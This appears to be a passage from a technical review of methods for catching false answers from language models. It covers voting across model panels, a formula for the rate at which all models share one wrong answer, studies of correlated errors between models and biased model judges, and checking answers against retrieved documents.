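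On five of the seven benchmarks, having a model score its own candidate answers did worse than counting them. Liu attributes this to the model judging its answers with the same gaps in knowledge that produced them. But the test used one plain prompt, and Liu accepts that a more elaborate one might do better.

The panel's advantage could also come from adding stronger models rather than more independent ones. Liu tested this by comparing panels of different models with repeated samples from each of those models, which kept average accuracy equal. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024, but the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The evidence that independence itself helps therefore comes mainly from AIME 2024, which has 30 questions.

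Other studies found no benefit from voting. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues polled models on five benchmarks, using up to 25 times the compute of a single answer, and found no consistent gain in accuracy. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Liu also concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

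For an operator who wants to catch false answers, whether disagreement predicts errors matters more than whether the vote improves accuracy. Liu's results on this partly conflict with those of Xue and Hamidieh. On AIME 2024, agreement between samples of one model was better at predicting whether the chosen answer was right than agreement between different models, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher. This is probably because a long calculation can go wrong in many ways, so errors on AIME tend to differ between samples and resampling catches them. The studies by Xue and Hamidieh, which consist largely of factual questions, are the better guide to factual errors that a model repeats across samples.

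Liu also tested a cheaper procedure that could replace the two-stage rule. It always asks two models, accepts their answer if they agree, and asks the other two only if they don't. It needed 2.1 calls per question on GSM8K and 3.4 on GPQA, and matched the full panel's accuracy on all five benchmarks Liu tried. It doesn't need ten samples from any model, and it compares every answer with a second model's, even when the first model would give the same wrong answer every time.

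### Deriving the shared-error floor

Liu derives a formula for the shared-error floor, the share of questions on which every model on the panel gives the same wrong answer. It has four inputs:

- *M* is the number of models.
- *a* is their average accuracy.
- *ρ* is the average error correlation between pairs of models.
- *s* is the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that other models also tend to give. Liu calls this answer the attractor.

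The derivation starts by giving each question its own difficulty, expressed as the chance *p* that any one model answers it correctly. Across questions, *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1, with mean *a* and a parameter *k* that controls its spread. All questions are about equally hard when *k* is large, but when *k* is small, most are either easy for every model or hard for every model, so the models tend to fail together. The error correlation *ρ* is 1/(*k* + 1), so *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1.

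Once the difficulty of a question is fixed, the formula treats the models as independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives a product with one factor for each model:

Π from *j* = 0 to *M* − 1 of [((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*)]

Each factor is the chance that the next model fails after *j* others have failed. The first factor is simply 1 − *a*. Later factors are larger, because each failure is evidence that the question is hard. Finally, all *M* wrong models must give the attractor rather than some other wrong answer, which happens with probability *s*^*M*. The full formula is

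floor = *s*^*M* · Π from *j* = 0 to *M* − 1 of [((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*)]

If three models are each right 80 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, then *k* = 1 and (1 − *a*)*k* = 0.2. The first model is wrong with probability 0.2. If it is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 1.2/2 = 0.6, and if both are wrong, the third is wrong with probability 2.2/3 = 0.73. All three are therefore wrong on 8.8 percent of questions. With *s* = 0.6, multiplying by *s*³ = 0.216 gives a floor of 1.9 percent.

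If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 0.2³ = 0.8 percent of questions, and the floor would be 0.17 percent. The correlation makes the floor 11 times as high, at 1.9 percent. The floor also depends on the attractor, and rises to 6.4 percent with *s* = 0.9.

Adding a fourth model lowers the floor from 1.9 to 0.9 percent when *s* is 0.6, but only from 6.4 to 4.6 percent when *s* is 0.9. Adding models therefore helps least with falsehoods that most of them have learned. With only two models, the floor is 4.3 percent when *s* is 0.6, which is a drawback of the cheaper procedure that stops when two models agree. That procedure may return the same answers as the full panel, but it loses the warning that disagreement from the other two models would provide.

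A realistic *s* may be well above 0.6 on multiple-choice questions. In a small comparison by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 GPQA questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. If there is a single attractor, two wrong models both choose it with probability *s*², so ten out of 15 implies an *s* of about 0.8.

The formula also uses the same *s* for every question, so it underestimates the floor if some questions have a much stronger attractor than others. If *s* is 1 on half the questions and 0.2 on the other half, the average is still 0.6, but the floor for the three models is 4.4 percent instead of 1.9. Common misconceptions probably produce this pattern, with nearly all the wrong models giving the same answer on some questions and very few doing so on the rest.

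### Predicted and measured floors

Liu counted how often all four models gave the same wrong answer and compared the results with two versions of the formula. The first has one attractor, as above. The second allows several attractors per question, each with its own share of the wrong answers, and replaces *s*^*M* with the sum of each share raised to the power *M*. All figures are percentages of questions.

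| Benchmark | Measured floor | Predicted, one attractor | Predicted, several attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| MATH-500 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| GPQA | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3 | 41.1 | 15.5 |

The one-attractor version predicts a floor that is far too high on MMLU-Pro and far too low on OlympiadBench. The other version is off by 0.9 percentage points on average, but its prediction for OlympiadBench is still only about half the actual floor.

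Liu calls the formula "parameter-free" because nothing in it is adjusted to fit the floors. The formula still requires the models' accuracy, error correlation and attractor shares, which an operator can measure only on questions with known answers. Anyone with such questions can also count the unanimous errors directly. The formula is more useful for estimating what would happen with a larger or smaller panel.

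The floor is near zero on competition mathematics, which Liu attributes to the models giving different wrong answers. On MATH-500, a simpler reason is that the models rarely fail. AIME is better evidence for Liu's explanation. The panel's most common answer was wrong on 30 percent of the 2024 questions and 57 percent of the 2025 ones, yet the four models never all agreed on a wrong answer. But there were only 60 questions, so the true floor could be as high as about 5 percent. The result doesn't extend to all mathematics, because the floor on OlympiadBench is higher than on GPQA.

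Selective risk can also be high when the floor is low. On GPQA, the four models were unanimous on only 26 of 198 questions, and they were wrong on six of those. A gate that released only unanimous answers would have had a coverage of 13 percent and a selective risk of 23 percent, even though the floor is 3 percent. On MMLU-Pro, it would have released 48 percent of the answers, and 30 percent of those would have been wrong. On MATH-500, it would have released 85 percent, with only 0.5 percent wrong.

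Liu attributes the high floor on MMLU-Pro to its ten-option format, arguing that the format forces wrong answers to coincide. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA has only four options. If four models chose at random among the wrong options, they would all agree 1 time in 27 with four options and 1 time in 729 with ten. Many models must be choosing the same wrong options on some MMLU-Pro questions, or some of the official answers must be wrong.

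### The six unanimous errors on GPQA

Liu checked all six GPQA questions on which the panel gave a unanimous answer that was marked wrong. Two were grading mistakes. On a question about titration, the models gave the two correct pH values in a sentence, while the official answer separated them with a semicolon. On a physics question with several correct statements, the models answered "1, 2, and 4" and the official answer was "1, 2, 4". Without these two, the floor is four in 198, or 2.0 percent.

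Liu counts the other four as real errors that come from a shared convention or assumption:

- The models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1900 kJ/mol. The official answer is 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity per gram.
- They linked an absorption line from a distant source to the 21 cm line of hydrogen. The official answer is the cold atomic gas between the stars.
- They calculated 2,500 revolutions for a particle in a synchrocyclotron, a type of accelerator. The official answer is 3,536.
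- They identified the right fluorinated product of a chemical reaction but all left out the labels that describe its arrangement in space.

Only the synchrocyclotron case is plainly a shared false answer. The two figures differ by a factor of √2, which suggests that all four models made the same wrong assumption rather than separate arithmetic errors. The enthalpy answer is correct in another unit, and the chemical answer is incomplete. The astronomy case is hard to judge, because astronomers use 21 cm absorption to detect cold atomic gas and Liu doesn't quote the models' full answers. By a strict standard, the panel may have shared as few as one or two false answers in 198 questions.

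The six cases also cast doubt on the grading. Liu describes matching option letters on GPQA, but the answers in these cases are numbers and phrases. The panel's accuracy of 37 percent is also surprisingly low, since Ding measured 63 percent for one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 48 GPQA questions. If the grader compared free text, it could have marked many correct answers wrong and missed cases where the models gave the same wrong answer in different words. The measured 3.0 percent could then be too high or too low, and it would be weak evidence of how often the models choose the same wrong option when given only four.

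## How often different models give the same wrong answer

A second model helps catch a model's repeated errors only if it doesn't make the same errors. To measure this, researchers take the questions that both models got wrong and calculate how often they gave the same wrong answer. They leave out the other questions because good models agree on most questions by being right. Two models that are each 90 percent accurate must agree on at least 80 percent of the questions, even if they never fail on the same one.

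The rate at which models give the same wrong answer means little unless it is compared with the rate expected by chance. On a question with four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones will match a third of the time. With ten options, they will match one time in nine. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always match, because there is only one wrong answer. On an open question, chance matches are rare because there is no fixed list of answers.

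Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 open models and 12,032 questions with up to ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Almost every pair agreed more often than chance.

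Related models gave the same wrong answer more often. On HuggingFace, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Choosing a second model from another company therefore does less to avoid shared errors than one might hope.

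Models from different companies can also give nearly identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. By comparison, two Llama models, one of which was built on the other's language model, matched 97 percent of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3. An operator who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of the errors they shared.

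Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which counts all agreement and then subtracts what accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would pick the same option if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If both models are right on 80 percent of four-option questions, expected agreement is 65.3 percent: 64 percent from both being right and 1.3 percent from matching errors. If they actually agree on 80 percent of the questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. κ would be 0 for unrelated models and 1 for identical ones.

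Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher κ. This isn't fully independent support for the first study, since both used data from the same HuggingFace leaderboard. The models are also now old.

### When a judge shares the error

Researchers often use one model to grade another because human grading is slow and expensive. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested how shared errors affect the grades by using the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key. A graded model then gets credit whenever it matches the judge, even if both are wrong, and loses credit whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

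Suppose the judge is right on 80 percent of questions, the graded model is right on 60 percent, and both are wrong on 15 percent. Both are then right on 55 percent. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong, that adds 9 points, and the measured accuracy is 64 percent instead of 60. If they matched only at the chance rate of one third, that would add 5 points, and the measured accuracy would happen to be correct.

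In the leaderboard data, each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family. It underrated models that were more accurate, because it could not give them credit for correct answers to questions it got wrong.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judge models used their own knowledge to grade free-text answers. They had nine judges grade 39 other models on 8,707 questions. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5 7B's 41 percent. Even after adjusting for accuracy, they found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own.

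An operator testing an honesty gate may use a judge model to decide which released answers were false. The judge will mark as correct any errors it shares with the tested model, so the measured selective risk will be too low.

### Newer models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The paper gives no chance level for this figure, and it may be higher than one third, the chance of picking a given wrong option at random. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning, measures convergence as the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. If the Colombian figure uses the same measure, a question that only one model missed scores 100 percent. Two wrong models choosing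 at random would score 67 percent on average, and four would score 59 percent. The 87 percent would still be above chance, but by much less than a one-third baseline suggests.

The paper says the majority vote failed to match the best single model because of these shared errors. But giving weak and strong models equal votes can explain much of that gap. The models averaged only 74.6 percent, and the vote scored 84.3 percent, almost ten points above the average and higher than 11 of the 15 models. The paper also concludes that the group "knows" the answers because at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

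All 15 models missed the same five questions, so the shared-error floor is at most 1.6 percent. One of the five asked about a document that the models didn't receive, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested legal doctrine. On the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a more concrete option instead. None of the five clearly shows a false belief that all the models share.

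Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA science questions. To estimate how often the models' wrong answers would match by chance, Ding repeatedly shuffled their wrong answer letters among the questions and counted the matches. Shuffling preserves the models' habits, such as avoiding option D.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from letter habits |
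|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The first two results are unlikely to be luck, but the third could be. The three rows also aren't independent, because they all use the same GPT-4.1 answers. Ding had sampled each model many times, so the comparison can also show how consistent each model's answers were, which the leaderboards can't. On the questions where both models were wrong, GPT-4.1's self-consistency averaged 0.84 to 0.93 and the Claude models' averaged 0.70 to 0.87. Resampling would therefore have missed most of the errors that a second model missed.

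*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) reports the largest count of unanimous errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the baseline for comparison is how often all four models would be wrong if their errors were independent. Given their accuracies of 74.5 to 81.5 percent, that would happen on about five questions. Some questions are harder for every model, which alone would raise that number, but 172 is much higher than five.

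However, the count depends heavily on the answer key. On 75 of the 172 questions, the models answered that a script is used for religion, but it is coded as secular in Fukui's database. Fukui codes the Mongolian script this way because it has long been a national script, but accepts that historians could reasonably disagree about this feature. Some of the other 97 unanimous errors may be correct answers too. For example, all four models gave the direction of three ancient Egyptian scripts as right to left. These answers are counted as wrong because the direction of hieroglyphs varies, but standard descriptions of hieratic and demotic do give right to left.

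### Tempting options, favourite letters and faulty keys

Two models can choose the same wrong option without having learned the same falsehood. The usual chance level of 33 percent assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of a well-written test. Suppose that models that don't know the answer choose one wrong option 70 percent of the time, another 20 percent and the third 10 percent. Two such models, choosing independently, will match 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54 percent of the time. That would account for most of the gap between 33 percent and the 60 percent measured on Helm. On multiple-choice questions, a gate that relies on a second model misses these shared errors whatever their cause. Open questions don't list a tempting wrong option, so models may give the same wrong answer less often there.

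Models can also give the same wrong answer because they favour the same letter. Ali (*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, 2026) asked 24 models 500 four-option questions four times each, moving the options along by one letter each time. If models fail on the same questions because they lack the same knowledge, the pattern of errors should stay with the questions when the options move. After allowing for overall skill, the strongest pattern moved with the letters. It depended largely on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that answered A 81 percent of the time. When Ali counted a question as right only if the model got it right in all four positions, the remaining pattern was barely detectable and came mainly from a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

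This is a good reason to distrust correlations that include very small models, and HuggingFace's 349 models probably include many. But Ali tested which questions models miss together, not whether they choose the same wrong option, so the result doesn't overturn the leaderboard findings. Ding still found more matches than expected after allowing for models' tendency to favor certain answer letters. Ali also found some support for cross-model checks, since agreement with two larger models flagged Qwen2.5 7B's errors better than agreement among 100 of its own samples.

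A faulty answer key also makes models appear to share errors, even when they have no misconceptions in common. This raises the proportion of joint failures with matching answers most for the most accurate models. In a hypothetical four-option test, the key is wrong on 3 percent of questions, and every model picks the correct option on those. When models fail on the other questions, they pick a wrong option at random. If two weak models are both marked wrong on 25 percent of questions, they give the same "wrong" answer on 3 + 22/3 = 10.3 percent, which is 41 percent of their joint failures. For two strong models both marked wrong on only 6 percent, the figure is 3 + 3/3 = 4 percent, or 67 percent of their joint failures.

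Some of the rise that the leaderboard studies found could come from this. Harder questions are a less likely cause, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on them. The obvious remedy is to recheck recurring answers that were marked wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026), a set of Dutch puzzles in which one word must fit three clues, had 18,866 different rejected answers, too many to check in full. It therefore reviewed every one that occurred at least six times, added the valid ones to the answer key and scored all the models again.

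### Questions without options

There is less evidence from open questions, and most of it doesn't measure whether two models give the same false answer to the same question. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, write programs in the Rust language for 2,794 tasks. They looked for references to crates (Rust's code packages) that don't exist. Such names are a security risk because an attacker can register them.

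About 22 percent of the references were to nonexistent crates. Some of these were the names of real parts of Rust's standard library that the models had treated as separate crates, and 55 percent of those were names that more than one model produced. The others were mostly slight misspellings of real crates or names borrowed from elsewhere, and only 25 percent of them came from more than one model.

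Even the 55 percent may overstate how often models make the same error. It counts names across the whole set of tasks, so two models could have used the same name for different requests. Half of the ten most common names, including "tu32" and "thashset", are ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front. That looks more like a program misreading tab characters than a mistake by the models.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate. The main set had 529 questions, and the 15 open models had 3 to 72 billion weights. Since the answers are numbers, the error is the difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the true value, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. They split each error into three parts:

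error = the model's overall bias + its extra error on this question + the variation of this one answer

Averaging many answers from one model reduces only the error that varies from answer to answer. The error shared by all of a model's answers accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in errors, so 30 answers from one model carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the typical error by only 1.7 percent. Letting copies of a model see each other's answers and revise their own reduced the spread of answers by 93 percent but hardly changed the error. A user who saw only the final answers would have seen strong agreement that did not reflect any real gain in accuracy.

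Different models also erred in the same direction on the same questions. Their average errors per question had a correlation of 0.83, but a few extreme quantities inflated it. All the models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. With this tendency removed and the extreme cases handled more carefully, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams made up of a single model, but no mixture beat the best model.

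Faulty answer keys explain little of the shared error. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the questions, and removing them barely changed it. But the correlation shows only that models err in the same direction. One may answer 10,000 and another 50,000 when the correct answer is a million, and a check for matching answers would flag the difference.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. These correlations are harder to interpret because an unexpected outcome makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. However, the paper gives the usual correlation among human forecasters as only 0.1 to 0.3.

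So models tend to fail on the same open questions, as they do on multiple-choice ones, but their wrong answers probably match less often, as with the three different wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation. This makes agreement more informative on open questions. Suppose two models are each right on 70 percent of questions and both wrong on 20 percent, so both are right on 60 percent. If their wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, as on Helm, a gate that releases only answers on which they agree has coverage of 72 percent and selective risk of 17 percent. If their wrong answers match only 20 percent of the time, coverage is 64 percent and selective risk falls to 6 percent. The 20 percent match rate is invented, and none of these studies measures the real rate for ordinary factual questions.

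### Why models share errors

Overlapping training text is the most common explanation. Fukui argues that models from four companies, with different designs, would make the same mistakes only if the mistakes came from text they all learned from. Web pages often describe the sacred uses of well-known scripts such as Hebrew and Ge'ez, but rarely cover the everyday uses of obscure ones. A model may therefore describe an unfamiliar script as religious too. The four models overestimated and underestimated the same features, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.98, but agreed much less in which scripts they handled well (0.37 to 0.58). This pattern fits a shared stereotype better than a set of separate false facts. The evidence is indirect, because nobody changed the training text to see whether the errors changed.

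Developers could also spread errors by using a stronger model to write example answers for training, since those answers will contain some of its mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to limit this effect, but a developer could still have trained on a competitor's output. Similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes, but the cause could be copied answers or similar training methods. Their preliminary analysis of Mamba, an alternative to the design that most language models use, suggests that changing the architecture may not make errors more diverse.

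Other shared errors look like shortcuts or conventions. When a model doesn't know the size of something, pulling its estimate towards a few million is reasonable, and models could learn to do this separately. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the misplaced Rust names come from Python, where importing a module and importing a package look much the same. Python is far more common in training text, so a model that knows less about Rust may fall back on Python's rules. A second model with the same gap will probably do the same, so asking more models won't help much.

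An operator may be able to estimate which closed models will fail together from how they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They then used a file-compression program to measure how much two models' texts have in common. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x and C(xy) is the size of both texts compressed together, the distance is

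[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

The distance is near 0 if the second text repeats the first, because compressing them together takes hardly any extra space, and near 1 if they have nothing in common. Tieman and Markou also compressed randomly scrambled versions of the texts and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled versions could explain, since that part reflects only which characters a model uses.

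They compared this distance with how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. To account for tempting options, they estimated the chance level for each question from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided. This doesn't fully account for difficulty, so some of the agreement above chance comes from models failing on the same hard questions. In the fifth of pairs whose texts differed most, this excess agreement was about half that of the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). Differences in meaning between the responses did not help predict it.

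The relationship is weak. After adjusting for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.22, though it was negative on all ten benchmarks. An operator could use the method to narrow the choice of a second model without labelled answers, but would still need some to find out how many errors the chosen pair shares.

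## Checking an answer against good evidence

The checks so far compare an answer with the output or internal activity of a language model, so a falsehood that all the models involved have learned can pass them all. An evidence check compares the answer with documents instead. Finding good documents is a separate problem, because sources can be false, missing or out of date. Even with a correct and relevant source, the check can fail if it overlooks a claim or misjudges what the source supports.

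### From an answer to a verdict

Take the answer "Charles Dickens's last novel was *Bleak House*, which he left unfinished when he died at his home in Kent in 1870." A typical evidence checker handles it in five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one thing.
2. Write a search query for each claim, such as "Dickens last novel".
3. Retrieve passages. Suppose the search finds a short biography, according to which Dickens finished *Bleak House* in 1853 and was still writing *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* when he died in 1870.
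4. Have a model judge whether the passages support a claim, contradict it or leave it undecided.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score or a decision about the whole answer.

| Claim | Verdict | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Dickens's last novel was *Bleak House* | Contradicted | False |
| Dickens left *Bleak House* unfinished | Contradicted | False |
| Dickens died in 1870 | Supported | True |
| Dickens died at his home in Kent | Undecided | True |

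Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this approach with *FActScore*. They split biographies written by three commercial systems into single claims and had people check each one against Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. An answer's FActScore is the share of its claims that the source supports, which is one in four for the Dickens answer. The average was 42 percent for InstructGPT, 58 percent for ChatGPT and 71 percent for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Min and colleagues also automated the check, using a language model as the judge.

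SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its evidence from Google Search and counts supported and unsupported claims separately. *FactAlign* (2024) followed SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

More recent systems keep the same basic steps. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) looks up five Wikipedia pages per claim. It replaces FActScore's instructions for splitting text into claims, which suit biographies but often produce uncheckable claims on other topics. *LLMpedia* (2026) checks encyclopedia articles that a language model has written. It searches only for the name of the article's subject, so that the search isn't biased by a false claim towards pages that seem to confirm it.

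The share of supported claims is useful for comparing models but less useful for an honesty gate. ChatGPT's biographies contained 35 claims on average, so one with a single false claim would score 97 percent. Requiring support for every claim would block many correct answers. If the judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported claims, each independently, a fully correct biography of 35 claims will pass only 17 percent of the time (0.95³⁵). A gate could instead block answers with a contradicted claim and hedge or escalate those with an undecided one. FActScore can't do this because it has only two verdicts, so the claims about Kent and *Bleak House* both count as "not supported".

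### Why repetition doesn't help a false answer pass

Resampling could not expose LLaDA's error because the model named *Bleak House* three times out of three. An evidence check compares the answer with the biography, so it can distinguish a repeated error from a repeated truth. It also works on closed models, because it needs only one answer and no access to the model.

Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches on Scientist QA, their set of questions about pairs of similar scientists. Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, and several detectors scored the same answers. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, was one of the detectors and received the full profiles of both scientists. The table gives the AUROCs. The last column covers only the questions for which Llama could state both facts needed for the answer when asked for each one separately.

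| Detector | All questions | Llama knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| SAPLMA (a probe) | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | 0.987 | 0.926 |

Semantic entropy did little better than guessing, while MiniCheck, when it compared the two candidate answers, rated nearly every wrong answer as more suspect than the right ones. But MiniCheck had a large advantage, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. They gave it the profiles they had used to write the questions, so the deciding fact should always have been there. There were also only two possible answers. Its score of 0.987 is therefore best read as how well a checker can do when the right evidence has already been found.

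Larger commercial models also made few errors when given the profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist on 23.9 percent of questions when it saw only the names, but on 0.2 percent when it saw the profiles before answering. With the profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors. An operator who has good documents should therefore give them to the model before it answers, and also use them to check the answer afterwards.

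### Claims lost in splitting

Splitting hardly matters for a one-word answer like "baseball", but in a long answer, any claim the splitter omits goes unchecked. In a human review of *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster checker of this kind, claims were missing in about 29 percent of cases. In half of those, the system had extracted claims only from the last few sentences of the response.

A splitter can also separate the details that make a sentence false when combined. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that dates the first Moon landing to 16 July 1969. According to the source text, that was the launch date, and the landing came four days later. If a splitter produced "Apollo 11 took place in July 1969" and "Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon", the source would support both claims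 and the error would be missed.

Splitting an answer into claims can also go wrong when a claim leaves out a condition, uses a pronoun that the judge can't resolve, or adds something the answer never said. *MedScore* (2025) describes all three problems in medical answers. The third seems to be the easiest to avoid. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), 99 percent of the claims extracted by a system called Claimify followed from the original text.

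Splitting an answer into claims may not be worth the trouble when the judge is a capable model. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had four large models from 2024 look for errors in summaries, either claim by claim or by reasoning about the whole summary. The models found 48 percent of the errors with splitting and 57 percent without, with similar shares of false alarms. Much of the gap came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which found 30 percent with splitting and 54 percent without. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only when each claim comes with its own evidence and the verdicts on the separate claims are reliable.

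### Judges that rely on their own memory

Facts that a judge model has already learned can influence its verdict even when it is given the source. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 errors that each model had missed. For all four models, the most common kind was a true detail that the source didn't contain. In one example, the source mentions a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid. The summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, but nothing in the source supports that.

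To find out why the models missed such details, annotators replaced them with similar but false ones. If a summary correctly placed a protest in London, for example, the false version might name another British city. The source mentioned neither the true details nor the false ones, yet the models caught 88 percent of the false versions. So the models were largely checking the details against what they had learned, although the task was to check them against the source.

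A judge that fails to flag a true addition does no harm to a user who only wants true answers. But a judge that shares the answering model's misconception may pass a false addition for the same reason. This is most likely when the source doesn't mention the point, because the judge then has only its memory to check it against.

A judge model doesn't always follow a source that contradicts its memory, either. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade answers against a reference answer, then swapped the reference for a wrong one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, which is no better than chance because half the answers matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. Reasoning probably helps, since the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B scored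 85 percent with the swapped references and the ordinary version scored 49 percent.

In that test, the judge's memory was right and the reference was wrong, but a gate needs to work when the source is right and the judge is wrong. Lee and colleagues also took questions that a judge had answered incorrectly and had it grade with either the correct reference or its own wrong answer as the reference. The judges were about equally accurate in both cases, which is mildly reassuring. But some of the wrong answers may have been guesses, and a correct source may override a guess more easily than a falsehood that the judge has learned well.

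Newer models can still depart from a source they have been told to follow. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to ignore their own beliefs and answer only from a passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. Some of the implausible passages were absurd, such as one that attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. A correct source will rarely look that unlikely, so the gap probably overstates the problem for checking answers against good evidence.

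A model judging its own answers is the extreme case of a judge sharing the answerer's misconceptions. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the claims in biographies it had written. Without a source, it accepted 90 percent of them, whereas people using Wikipedia had accepted 58 percent. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, it accepted 65 percent, so the passages removed most of the excess. Shared errors can't fully explain the excess, because ChatGPT without a source was even more lenient toward InstructGPT's biographies.

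Min and colleagues report that their best automatic versions estimate a system's average score to within two percentage points. Claims wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected cancel out in that average, so fewer than 98 percent of the individual verdicts may be right. Even labelling claims at random would come within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's true score. A gate acts on individual verdicts, so evaluating it requires separate rates for missed errors and false alarms.

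### How well current judges read a source

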